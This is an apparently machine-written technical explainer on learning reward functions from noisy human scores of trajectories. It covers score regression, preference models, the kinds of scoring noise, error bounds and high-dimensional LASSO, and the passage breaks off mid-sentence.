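# Learning reward functions from noisy human scores: suboptimal demonstrations and high-dimensional states

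## What it means to learn a reward from scores

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that turn human feedback into a numerical goal for a computer program. These methods are useful because, for many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good goal by hand. One way to gather feedback is to show people recordings of behaviour and ask them to score each one. The people need not be able to do the task themselves, and the recordings may show poor performances. The quality of the learned goal depends on how much error the scores contain and how much of the task the recordings cover.

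### States, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns to collect as much reward as it can. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, cut a satellite image into squares and gave each square a value for a vehicle crossing it: 10 for road, 1 for grass, 0 for dirt, −5 for shrubs and −10 for trees. Each square is a state, and the list of values is the reward function. A move to a neighbouring square is an action, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short piece of one.

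The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a drive over road, road and then trees has a return of 10 + 9 − 8.1 = 10.9. A drive over grass, grass and then road has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 10.0. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

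Listing a reward for every state is impractical when there are many states. Much of the work on scores therefore describes a state by features, which are numbers that record what is in it, and makes the reward a weighted sum of them. The example has five features, one for each kind of ground, and the weights are the five values above. The reward is $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, and the return of a trajectory τ is $w \cdot \psi(\tau)$, where $\psi(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)$ is the discounted sum of each feature. For the first drive, these sums are 1.9 for road and 0.81 for trees. A policy's feature expectations are the average of $\psi(\tau)$ over the trajectories it produces.

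### From demonstrator to judge

When nobody can write down a reward function, the older approach is to infer it from demonstrations by someone who does the task well, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples, because people do both easily but would struggle to specify the reward. Even with a perfect demonstrator, many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, and some of them lead to different behaviour in states the demonstrator never visited.

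IRL also needs an assumption about how the demonstrator acts, typically that the demonstrator is optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that real data often come from several people of differing and limited skill. The most popular form of IRL relaxes the assumption by treating departures from the best action as random mistakes, as Gleave and Toyer explain. Repeated mistakes are harder to deal with. According to Kim and colleagues, methods that maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations tend to give high reward to states that are visited often. If a driver keeps sliding into the trees because the vehicle steers badly, these methods can give high reward to being in the trees.

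Collecting more demonstrations does not fix this. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, or more or less random than the learner assumes, the learned reward has a bias that no amount of data removes. A learner also cannot, in general, recover both the demonstrator's goal and the demonstrator's failings from behaviour alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) credits that result to Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) and concludes that a method must either assume a model of the behaviour or learn one from other data.

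Some tasks have no expert to copy. In *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012) studied a telephone system that books technician visits and chooses a neutral, calm or dynamic style of speech at each decision point. No human operator could say which style was better, so they learned a reward from users' ratings of 740 calls on a scale from −1 to 1. An algorithm called distance minimisation chose reward weights that brought each call's predicted return as close as possible to its rating. They fitted the weights on 540 calls, and on the other 200 the predictions differed from the ratings by 0.29 on average.

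A forerunner was the work of Freire da Silva and colleagues (2006), in which an evaluator picked the better of two policies. The algorithm was already in the 2012 paper, though later papers trace it to a follow-up, *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2013), which used the learned rewards to train dialogue policies. Score regression is a plainer name for the method, which Burchfiel and colleagues call DM-IRL and El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) call SBIRL in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

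The calculation is ordinary linear regression. Each scored trajectory supplies one row of a matrix M, namely its feature totals ψ(τ), and one entry of a vector of scores $\tilde{v}$. The learned weights are

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \lVert Mw - \tilde{v} \rVert .$$

Perfect scores for the two drives above give the equations 1.9 w_road + 0.81 w_trees = 10.9 and 0.81 w_road + 1.9 w_grass = 10.0. Three more drives would determine all five weights if they mixed the kinds of ground differently enough.

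The person's job is now to judge performances. Burchfiel and colleagues compare this to scoring an athlete or reviewing a restaurant, since the judge need not be good at the task. She may score her own performances, the learner's or a stranger's. Scoring also has a practical advantage, because a judge can score logs from a system already in use. To cover a wide range of behaviour, demonstrators would have to act badly or at random. El Asri and colleagues remark in the 2016 paper that people find it hard to act badly on demand, and harder still to act at random.

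Burchfiel and colleagues replace IRL's assumption of a near-optimal demonstrator with that of a near-optimal scorer, who must report something close to the discounted sum of rewards. A judge who scores a drive by its worst moment violates this assumption, even if the scores are consistent.

A score belongs to the whole trajectory, so treating it as the reward of the last state can't replace the regression. El Asri and colleagues note that trajectories can earn similar scores and end in the same state while differing greatly in, for instance, length. Of the two drives, the one that ends in the trees scores 10.9 and the one that ends on the road scores 10.0, so crediting each score to the final square would wrongly make trees worth more than road.

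A milder variant gives the agent each recorded dialogue's own score as a reward when that dialogue ends, without attributing the score to the final state. The agent then gets no information about which step helped. In the 2013 paper, El Asri and colleagues compared this with two learned reward functions that spread the reward over every step, training on 600 simulated dialogues. The end-only reward led to the lowest mean performance, 0.007, against 0.062 for distance minimisation and 0.13 for a method that first estimates the value of each state. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.1 and overlap, so this is weak evidence that spreading the reward over every step helps, though the claim is plausible.

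### Scores, rating classes and preferences

A score is a number for a whole trajectory or segment. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses whole numbers from 1 to 10 and fits a neural network, the reward model, by minimising the squared difference between each score and the sum of the predicted rewards. Taken at face value, scores carry the most information of any of these forms of feedback, because they show both how good a trajectory is and how much better it is than another.

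In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) have people sort trajectories into ordered rating classes, such as bad, neutral and good. The learner can infer that every trajectory in a higher class has a higher return than every trajectory in a lower one, but not how much higher, or how trajectories within a class are ordered.

With a pairwise preference, the rater only picks the better of two trajectories, so each answer gives a single bit of information. Researchers use this form widely because they assume, as Metz and colleagues report, that people find comparing easier than scoring. Kharyal and colleagues observe that if both trajectories are poor, the rater can at most call them equal and has no way to indicate that both are poor.

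To learn from preferences, a method needs a link between returns and choices. Nearly always it is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring τ₁ to τ₂ a logistic function of the difference in their returns G:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta G(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta G(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))}}$$

In practice, G is often the undiscounted sum of predicted rewards over a short segment. The coefficient β represents the rater's reliability. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the trajectory with the higher return approaches 1. With β = 1, a rater comparing the two drives (10.9 against 10.0) would prefer the first about 71% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the difference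 in returns enters the formula, so adding 100 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is the complaint about two poor trajectories in algebraic form. The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes often when the returns are close and rarely when they are far apart.

### How scores go wrong

Scoring noise is the difference $\eta$ between the score $\tilde{v}$ and the true return $v$, so $\tilde{v} = v + \eta$. Both its size and its pattern matter.

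The mildest case is independent random error. For example, a judge scores the same drive 10 and then 12, for no reason connected with the drive. If such errors average zero, as El Asri and colleagues assume in their analysis, they cancel out as scores accumulate.

Rounding to a scale, by contrast, gives the same trajectory the same error each time, so asking for another score does not help. Burchfiel and colleagues note that this error is at most half the width of a step. On a scale with steps of five, both drives would score 10 and the difference between them would be lost.

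Miscalibration is a rater's own way of using the scale. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine a lenient reviewer whose scores all fall between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one whose scores fall between 0 and 0.4. Adding a constant to one reviewer's scores would roughly correct this difference, but not the one in their other example, where one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to the other's 0.1 and 0.9. If the lenient reviewer happens to score the woodland drives and the strict one the road drives, a regression on the pooled scores will assign a higher reward to trees.

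One person's standards can also drift. A clumsy drive may earn a 6 when every drive is clumsy and a 3 once the agent has improved. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which learns from people scoring an agent live, assumes that their standards stay fairly steady over short stretches even when they shift over a session. It therefore compares scores only within windows of ten, about five seconds of feedback.

Feature-dependent error is error whose probability depends on what the trajectories look like. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) defines it for preferences through a function N(τ₁, τ₂), the probability that a rater's label is reversed (a label flip). Its examples are two nearly identical clips and two clips that differ in a football too small to notice. If N is constant, the noise is uniform. Most earlier simulations used uniform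 noise; Christiano and colleagues (2017), for example, flipped a flat 10% of labels, as Metz and colleagues recount.

Errors that correlate with the features can also bias a reward learned from scores. Suppose a judge never notices shrubs and scores every drive as if they had no effect on the reward. The error is then exactly proportional to the amount of shrub in the drive, so the regression gives shrubs a weight of 0 instead of the true −5, no matter how many of these scores it uses.

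Sometimes the judge's scores are accurate, but the learner's description of the state leaves out information that affected them. In the 2012 telephone study, some callers accepted an appointment other than the one they had planned and rated the call poorly. The system recorded only that the call had ended in a booking. El Asri and colleagues found that the learned rewards were too high for these calls and too low for the successful ones, because both kinds ended in the same state.

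### Poor examples and too many dimensions

A reward can be learned from low-scoring trajectories if their coverage is good, meaning that they represent the situations good policies would visit. Five bad drives can determine all five weights if they cross the five kinds of ground in different proportions, and the learned reward will then favour an all-road route that nobody drove. Trajectories that are all poor in the same way lack this coverage. If every recorded drive stays in the woods, the scores provide no information about the value of road, and the fitted weight for road is just the method's default. A neural reward model still produces a number for situations outside the data, but that number is a guess, and training steers the agent towards states where the guess is too high.

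The other difficulty is that a state may have far more dimensions than there are scores. With k features, the regression needs at least k linearly independent trajectories for a unique solution. Burchfiel and colleagues ran one experiment with about 63,000 image features and at most 30 scored trajectories. With so few scores, infinitely many sets of weights can reproduce every score exactly, errors included, so choosing among them requires another criterion, such as a preference for few non-zero weights. The regression can also lack a unique solution when scores outnumber features. The telephone system had only nine summary states and 740 rated calls, but certain steps of the dialogue always occurred together, so it was impossible to determine from the ratings how much each step contributed.

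Evidence on these difficulties comes from theorems, simulations and human studies. A theorem holds for every task that meets its conditions, but the conditions can be demanding. Kharyal and colleagues, for example, require ratings to be free of noise. In a simulation, a scripted teacher (a program that stands in for the human rater) scores from a known reward function, so the experimenter can add a chosen amount of noise and measure its effect exactly. The choice of noise is still a guess about the errors people make, and Metz and colleagues call for human studies to find realistic values. Human studies include those real errors, but there is usually no true return to compare the ratings with. When El Asri and colleagues applied score regression to a dialogue system using real users' ratings, they had no information about how noisy the ratings were.

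## Theory: how scoring errors carry over to the learned policy

Scoring errors matter only if they lead the agent to a worse policy. When the reward is modeled as a weighted sum of known features, errors shift the fitted weights, which can make an inferior policy look like the best one. Burchfiel et al. and El Asri et al. each prove an upper bound on the resulting loss in value, assuming that the true reward has this form. The bound from Burchfiel et al. covers errors of any kind, including bias, but collecting more scores does not lower it. The bound from El Asri et al. falls as scores accumulate, provided that the errors average to zero.

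### From scores to weights

With n scored trajectories and k features, the matrix M of feature totals has n rows and k columns. If w is the vector of true weights, the true returns are v = Mw and the scores are $\tilde v = Mw + \eta$. Least squares picks the $\hat w$ that minimises $\lVert M\hat w - \tilde v\rVert^2$. At the minimum the gradient $2M^\top(M\hat w - \tilde v)$ is zero. If the columns of M are linearly independent, this gives a single solution:

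$$\hat w = (M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top \tilde v = w + (M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top \eta .$$

So the learned weights equal the true weights plus a linear function of the scoring errors. If the scores are perfect, the learned weights match the true weights, no matter how badly the recorded drivers drove.

Most of this section uses a small example with two kinds of ground, road and trees. Their true weights are 2 and −1, smaller than before to keep the arithmetic short. A judge scores three drives, A, B and C. She scores A one point too low, B one point too high, and C correctly.

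| Drive | Road total | Trees total | True return | Judge's score | Fitted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | −4 | −4 | −3.5 |

Drive B's totals are exactly halfway between those of A and C, so any linear reward must put B's return halfway between theirs. The judge's scores break this rule, because halfway between 7 and −4 is 1.5 and she gave B a 3. Least squares has to compromise. Here

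$$M^\top M = \begin{pmatrix}20 & 4\\ 4 & 20\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^\top\tilde v = \begin{pmatrix}34\\ -10\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat w = \begin{pmatrix}1.875\\ -0.875\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both weights are off by 0.125.

### A worst-case bound

Burchfiel and colleagues measure the quality of the scores by the largest scoring error, $\delta = \max_i |\tilde v_i - v_i|$, and the quality of the fit by the largest regression residual, $\varepsilon = \max_i |\hat w\cdot m_i - \tilde v_i|$, where $m_i$ is row i of M. In the example, both are 1.

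The value of a policy is w · p, where p stands for its feature expectations. Nobody has scored the policy itself, so the proof builds p out of trajectories that the judge did score. Write $p = \sum_i \alpha_i m_i$ with every $\alpha_i \ge 0$, choose the combination with the smallest sum, and call that sum α. The error in the policy's predicted value is then

$$\hat w\cdot p - w\cdot p = \sum_i \alpha_i\big[(\hat w\cdot m_i - \tilde v_i) + (\tilde v_i - v_i)\big].$$

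The square brackets contain a residual of size at most ε and a scoring error of size at most δ, so the whole sum is at most α(δ + ε). This bound is the paper's first theorem.

The number α measures how far a point lies beyond the data. It is at most 1 for any point in the convex hull of the scored trajectories (the set of their weighted averages) or between that hull and the origin. The origin needs no score because a trajectory with no accrued features has a return of zero under every linear reward. The point (8, 0) has twice the road of drive A, so its α is 2 and the bound on its error is 4. The actual error is 1, since the learned weights value the point at 15 and the true ones at 16. Some points cannot be written as combinations of the scored trajectories with non-negative coefficients. Burchfiel and colleagues handle these by adding the negative of every trajectory, with the negative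 of its score. Even then, a point outside the span of the rows cannot be written as such a combination, and the theorem gives no bound for it.

The step from prediction errors to policies is short. Let π* be the truly optimal policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy that is optimal for the learned weights, and suppose that both have α ≤ 1. Then

$$w\cdot\mu(\pi^*) \le \hat w\cdot\mu(\pi^*) + (\delta+\varepsilon) \le \hat w\cdot\mu(\hat\pi) + (\delta+\varepsilon) \le w\cdot\mu(\hat\pi) + 2(\delta+\varepsilon),$$

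where μ(π) denotes the feature expectations of π. The outer inequalities apply the first theorem to each policy. The middle one holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under $\hat w$. The learned policy therefore loses at most 2(δ + ε) in value.

The theorem as stated requires both policies to lie in the convex hull, but its proof uses only α ≤ 1. The difference matters in the example, where the three rows lie on one line and their hull is a segment. Suppose the agent can choose between a policy that accrues (0.5, 0.25) and one that accrues (1, 1.3). Neither is on the segment, but their α values are 0.19 and 0.58, so the bound of 2(1 + 1) = 4 still applies. The true values are 0.75 and 0.70, while the learned weights give 0.719 and 0.738, so the agent picks the second policy and loses 0.05 in true value.

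The bound of 4 is much larger than the actual loss of 0.05. Using the two actual α values reduces it to (0.19 + 0.58) × 2, or about 1.5. The rest of the gap comes from assuming that every error is in the most harmful direction, which can happen. Suppose the judge scores only A and C, giving 1.99 instead of 8 and 2.01 instead of −4. The regression fits these scores exactly, so ε = 0 and δ = 6.01. An agent that can drive either route then prefers the trees and loses 12, just under the bound of 12.02, so the factor of 2 cannot be reduced in general.

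A regression that minimises the largest residual also removes ε from the bound. The true weights fit every score to within δ, so this regression must achieve ε ≤ δ, and the loss is then at most 4δ. In the example, it lowers ε to 0.75 and the bound to 3.5, although its weights, (1.94, −0.81), are slightly further from the true weights than those of least squares. Burchfiel and colleagues prefer least squares in practice because it requires less computation and is less sensitive to outliers.

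The 4δ bound is convenient when errors have a known maximum. If rounding to steps of five is the only error, δ is at most 2.5 and the loss is at most 10. The bound is much less useful when judges make occasional large mistakes. A judge who once types 80 instead of 8 has a δ of 72, even if her other 999 scores are perfect. Collecting more scores cannot reduce δ, because δ is the largest error among all the scores.

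Burchfiel and colleagues intend the result to be applied after training, and they are a little optimistic in saying that everything except the scoring noise is then easy to calculate. The learned policy's α can be calculated, but the optimal policy's α cannot, because that policy depends on the unknown true weights. To be sure the condition holds, one would have to check every policy that might be optimal.

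### A bound that shrinks as scores accumulate

Burchfiel and colleagues do not attempt a bound in terms of the number of scores, because they make no assumption about where the trajectories come from. El Asri and colleagues assume that the trajectories are drawn independently from a single distribution. They also assume that the error in the score averages zero for every trajectory and that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

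Their argument compares two averages. Let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\psi\psi^\top]$ be the average, over trajectories, of the products of feature totals. The learned weights predict new scores worse than the true weights do, and the excess in mean squared error is exactly $(\hat w - w)^\top\Sigma(\hat w - w)$. The mean squared error in the reward of individual states has the same form, with $\Phi = \mathbb{E}_\nu[\phi\phi^\top]$ in place of Σ, where ν is some distribution over states. The reward error is therefore at most the excess prediction error times a ratio of eigenvalues, $\lambda_{\max}(\Phi)/\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$. A theorem by Hsu, Kakade and Zhang on linear regression limits the excess, and putting the two together gives, with probability at least 1 − q,

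$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(\hat R(s)-R(s))^2\big] \le \frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Phi)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2\big(k+2\sqrt{k\ln(9/q)}+2\ln(9/q)\big)}{n} + o\!\left(\frac1n\right).$$

(The paper uses δ for the failure probability q, not the largest scoring error.) Up to logarithmic factors, the squared error is of order σ²k/n times the eigenvalue ratio. Doubling the spread of the judge's errors therefore has the same effect as dividing the number of scores by four. For a fixed eigenvalue ratio, the number of scores needed to reach a given error grows in proportion to the number of features.

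The eigenvalue ratio depends on how much the mix of features varies between trajectories. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 drives, a third of them like A, a third like B and a third like C, with σ = 1. If road and trees are equally common under ν, the leading term limits the root-mean-square error in the reward to about 0.04, with 95% confidence. Suppose instead that A and C accrue (2.2, 1.8) and (1.8, 2.2). All the drives are then close to half road and half trees, so the sum of the two weights can be estimated well from the scores, but the difference can't. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ falls by a factor of 100 and the limit rises to 0.42.

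The bound also requires a minimum number of scores, $n \ge 6\rho^2 k\ln(9k/q)$, where ρ is at least 1 and grows if single trajectories can have unusually large feature totals. For the five kinds of ground in the satellite example, the minimum is at least 205 scores at 95% confidence.

For the value of the learned policy, El Asri and colleagues prove

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu'}\big[(V^{\pi^*}(s)-V^{\hat\pi}(s))^2\big] \le \frac{2\,(C_{\pi^*}+C_{\hat\pi})}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(\hat R(s)-R(s))^2\big],$$

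where ν′ is a distribution over starting states. The proof again uses the fact that $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the learned reward. What remains is the total reward error that each of the two policies meets on its way. A policy effectively adds up rewards over 1/(1 − γ) steps, which explains the horizon factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. It is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

The concentrability coefficient C_π compares how often a policy visits each state with the weight ν gives that state when averaging the reward error. If the optimal policy spends 30% of its discounted time on one bridge and ν gives that bridge a probability of 5%, the coefficient is at least 6. If ν gives the bridge zero probability, the coefficient is infinite. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that such coefficients are the standard way to convert an error measured on the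 data into an error under another policy, but that they can be too pessimistic when the functions to be learned have some structure.

With a linear reward, a score for one stretch of road carries information about every other stretch. The theorem leaves the choice of ν open, and if ν is an even mixture of the states that π* and $\hat\pi$ visit, neither coefficient can exceed 2. Coverage then depends almost entirely on $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$, which reflects whether the scored trajectories mix the features in enough different ways. This helps because concentrability coefficients are hard to estimate, as El Asri and colleagues concede.

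Both their inequalities bound squared errors, so the value loss itself falls in proportion to 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many scores.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, drop the assumption of a linear reward. They consider tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and one unbiased noisy score per trajectory. They assume that the learner's candidate reward functions include the true one and that its set of value functions is rich enough. Their algorithm loses at most on the order of $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where C is a concentrability coefficient for the optimal policy alone.

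The learned policy's coefficient disappears because the algorithm is pessimistic. It searches for reward and value functions that fit the data well but make the policy being evaluated look as poor as possible compared with the recorded behaviour. A policy therefore gains nothing from optimistic estimates in states where the data are too limited to rule them out.

Ren and Xie also show that no algorithm can improve on H²/√n in general. Their hard case has deterministic transitions, one state per step and two actions, so the difficulty comes entirely from observing one number instead of H separate rewards. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the number of trajectories needed by 16. When the learner sees a reward at every step, the corresponding lower bound on the number of trajectories grows only eightfold. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) had already shown that, given good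 coverage, scoring only the outcome increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

That result depends on scores that add up over the steps. Ren and Xie also analyse an all-or-nothing score, which is 1 if every step succeeded and 0 otherwise, in tasks where the goal is also for every step to succeed. Almost every trajectory then scores 0, and the learner can't tell from a 0 which step failed. For 20 steps, guaranteeing an expected loss below 1/8 can take more than 260,000 trajectories, and each additional step doubles that number.

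### Bias, rounding and random error

The statistical bound requires errors that average zero, but the worst-case bound does not. Suppose the judge adds one point to the score of every drive in the example, giving 9, 3 and −3. The regression fits these scores perfectly with weights of 2.25 and −0.75, and a million more scores of the same three drives with the same error would produce the same weights. Only the worst-case bound applies here, and with δ = 1 and ε = 0 it limits the loss to 2.

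Now suppose her errors are independent and average zero. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives the appropriate measure of coverage for linear regression, which is $\sqrt{p^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}p}$ with $\hat\Sigma = M^\top M/n$. It plays much the same role as α. It equals 0.20 and 0.58 for the two policies in the example, and 3.16 for the point (8, 0). If the errors also have the same standard deviation σ, the standard error of a predicted value is this number times σ/√n. At (8, 0), the standard error is 1.83σ with three scores and 0.18σ with a hundred scores for each drive. The extra scores do not improve the worst-case bound, because α is still 2 and δ is no smaller.

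Rounding errors can either repeat or average out. They repeat only if the judge is perfectly consistent. If her impression of a drive worth 10.9 varies by a point or so before she rounds it to a whole number, some of her scores will be 10 and some 12, and their average will be very close to 10.9. A little inconsistency therefore makes the zero-mean assumption more realistic.

When a judge scores a drive by its worst moment, her scores differ systematically from the discounted sum of rewards, which violates the assumptions of El Asri and colleagues. In the worst-case bound, this gap counts towards δ and may make it so large that the bound is useless. If the features omit something that affects the true reward, neither bound holds as stated, because a policy's value is no longer a weighted sum of its feature expectations.

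### More features than scores

When there are more features (k) than scores (n), the matrix M has a null space of dimension at least k − n, so changing the weights along any direction in that space leaves every fitted score the same.

Suppose the judge has scored only drive B, giving it a 3 instead of a 2. Any two weights that add up to 1.5 reproduce her score. The residual ε is then 0, so δ + ε is 1, lower than the 2 obtained from three drives. Yet the weights (2, −0.5) favour an all-road route, while (−1, 2.5) favour an all-trees route. If the agent can choose between (4, 0) and (0, 4), the wrong choice earns it 12 less true reward. The theorem does not rule this out, because neither route is a multiple of (2, 2), so both lie outside the span of the data and no α exists for them.

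A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the scores are accurate. In the experiment with about 63,000 image features, 30 scored drives left at least 62,970 directions undetermined. The statistical bound doesn't help there either, because it would require more than six million scores.

Any guarantee in this regime needs an extra assumption about the weights. The usual one is sparsity, meaning that at most s of the k weights are not zero. Burchfiel and colleagues rely on it when they use LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights:

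$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \lVert Mw-\tilde v\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

They offer no theorem for this variant, but statisticians have studied it closely. Negahban, Ravikumar and colleagues (2010), in *A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers*, show that under certain conditions, with high probability,

$$\lVert\hat w-w\rVert_2^2 \le \frac{64\sigma^2}{\kappa^2}\cdot\frac{s\ln k}{n}, \qquad \lVert\hat w-w\rVert_1 \le \frac{24\sigma}{\kappa}\,s\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}} .$$

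The number of features now enters only through its logarithm. If five of the 63,000 weights matter, s ln k is about 55. Sparsity can also supply the guarantee that was missing for the all-road route, because the error in a policy's predicted value is at most $\lVert\hat w-w\rVert_1$ times the policy's largest feature expectation, even if the policy lies outside the span of the scored trajectories.

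With 30 scores and s = 5, though, the guarantee limits $\lVert\hat w-w\rVert_1$ to about 73σ/κ, which is useful only if the judge makes almost no errors.

The conditions, starting with sparsity, are also demanding. *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector* (Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov, 2008) points out that a function can be sparse in one set of features but not in another that spans the same space. For example, a reward with five non-zero weights on types of terrain may need thousands of non-zero weights if its features are the outputs of image filters instead.

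The constant κ comes from Bickel and colleagues' restricted eigenvalue condition. Ordinary least squares needs every possible change in the weights to alter the fitted scores, which is impossible when k exceeds n. With high probability, LASSO's total absolute error in the weights of irrelevant features is at most three times that for relevant features, so LASSO needs only changes within this limit to have a noticeable effect on the fitted scores. κ measures the size of that effect.

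If a feature that matters has an exact duplicate in the scored data, moving weight from one to the other does not change the predicted scores, and κ is zero. Suppose a certain brown texture appears in the scored drives wherever there are trees, and nowhere else. We then cannot tell from the scores whether the judge dislikes the texture or the trees. If the learned reward penalizes the wrong one, the error appears on a map where they occur separately.

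Whether real data satisfy such conditions depends partly on luck. For trajectories with normally distributed features, Negahban and colleagues describe a result guaranteeing the restricted eigenvalue condition once n exceeds a multiple of s ln k. If the unknown constants cancelled out, five relevant features out of 63,000 would require about 3,500 scores. In *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso*, van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009) compare the conditions in the literature and find that a weaker one, the compatibility condition, is enough for accurate prediction and holds for a fairly general class of data. Identifying exactly which features matter requires a much stricter condition, so a LASSO reward can predict scores well while attaching its weights to the wrong features.

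Finally, the noise must average zero, as in the statistical bound, and the penalty must be proportional to the noise level. With thousands of features, some will correlate with the judge's errors by chance, and the penalty must be large enough to suppress the largest of these correlations. For 30 scores and 63,000 features scaled as the theorem requires, λ should be about 146σ. Burchfiel and colleagues set λ by hand to 0.001, which they chose to be small compared with the scores. A penalty that small lets the weights reproduce most of the noise. Their results with many features, described in a later section, are evidence about one task and do not illustrate this theory.

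### Choosing what to have scored

In all of these results, the learner benefits from variety in the scored trajectories. Since the judge doesn't have to produce the trajectories herself, the learner could generate new ones for her to score, chosen to fill gaps in the data. One way to do this is to choose the feature expectations that would be most informative and then look for a policy that has them. Burchfiel and colleagues prove that finding such a policy is strongly NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can solve every case, even if all the numbers involved are small.

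Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a driving problem of this kind. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "v₁ or not v₂ or not v₄", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. The corresponding environment has one feature per variable and works as follows:

1. The agent starts at a random clause and chooses one of its three variables to make the clause true. It passes through a state where that variable's feature is −1 if the variable appears plainly in the clause and +1 if it appears with "not".
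2. It then arrives at a state that belongs to the variable and is the same for every clause. There it sets the variable to true, which adds +1 to the feature, or to false, which adds −1.

The two contributions cancel if the agent chooses v₁ in the clause above and sets it to true, but they add up to 2 if it chooses "not v₂" and sets v₂ to true. A deterministic policy sets v₂ the same way every time, so all such mismatches have the same sign and cannot offset one another. The policy's feature expectations are therefore all zero exactly when its choices solve the 3-SAT instance, so a fast method for finding such a policy would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

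This hardness result applies only to deterministic policies, though Burchfiel and colleagues define policies to allow random choices. Suppose half of the clauses that rely on v₂ contain v₂ and half contain "not v₂". A policy that sets v₂ by tossing a fair coin then has an average of zero, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. A suitably biased coin does the same for any other proportion. For randomised policies, the search is a linear programme over how often the policy takes each action in each state, which can be solved efficiently. For deterministic policies, Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) find in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* that a closely related problem is NP-complete with only two objectives.

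Randomising does not fully fix the plan, because a judge scores single trajectories rather than averages. A policy that takes the all-road route half the time and the all-trees route the other half has feature expectations of (2, 2), but none of its drives looks like drive B.

In practice the learner rarely needs an exact target. It can find the weighted combination of features, with weights of a fixed overall size, whose totals on the scored trajectories are closest to zero. It can then train a policy to maximize that combination, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. For the three near-identical drives from earlier, the combination is road minus trees, with totals of only 0.4, 0 and −0.4. The resulting policy would stay on the road, and the learner would find out more about the difference between the weights from one score for it than from many more scores of mixed drives.

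*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) goes further by combining the choice of trajectories with the task itself. The learner fits a least-squares reward to end-of-episode totals, much as in score regression, and treats the choice of its next policy as a linear bandit problem, in which each option's payoff is a linear function of its features. Its algorithm builds on a bandit method called OFUL, which keeps track of all the weights that are plausible given the scores so far and tries the option with the highest payoff under any of them. The agent therefore seeks scores where it is uncertain and the outcome might be good, and spends no effort on learning exactly how bad the poor options are. This version must be given the transition probabilities so that it can work out which states a policy will visit before trying it.

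## Theory: scores compared with preferences, and losses that correct for noise

Comparing two trajectories gives less information than scoring both, but people may compare more accurately than they score, so the better choice depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is. The usual method of learning from comparisons allows for mistakes when two trajectories have similar returns. Labels that flip for other reasons bias the learned reward, and a simple correction removes this bias if the flip rate is known.

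### When comparing beats scoring

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) assumes that each of d items, such as recorded drives, has an unknown quality between −B and B. A score is the quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_c. In a comparison, the rater perceives the difference in quality plus normal noise with standard deviation σ_o and picks whichever item seems better. This is the Thurstone model, which is similar to the Bradley–Terry model.

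Each method gets n judgements, spread evenly over the items or over the pairs. The yardstick is the minimax risk, which is the expected squared error of the best possible estimator on the hardest set of qualities. Each item gets n/d scores, so the risk per item with scores is dσ_c²/n. For comparisons, when n is large, Shah and colleagues prove that it lies between

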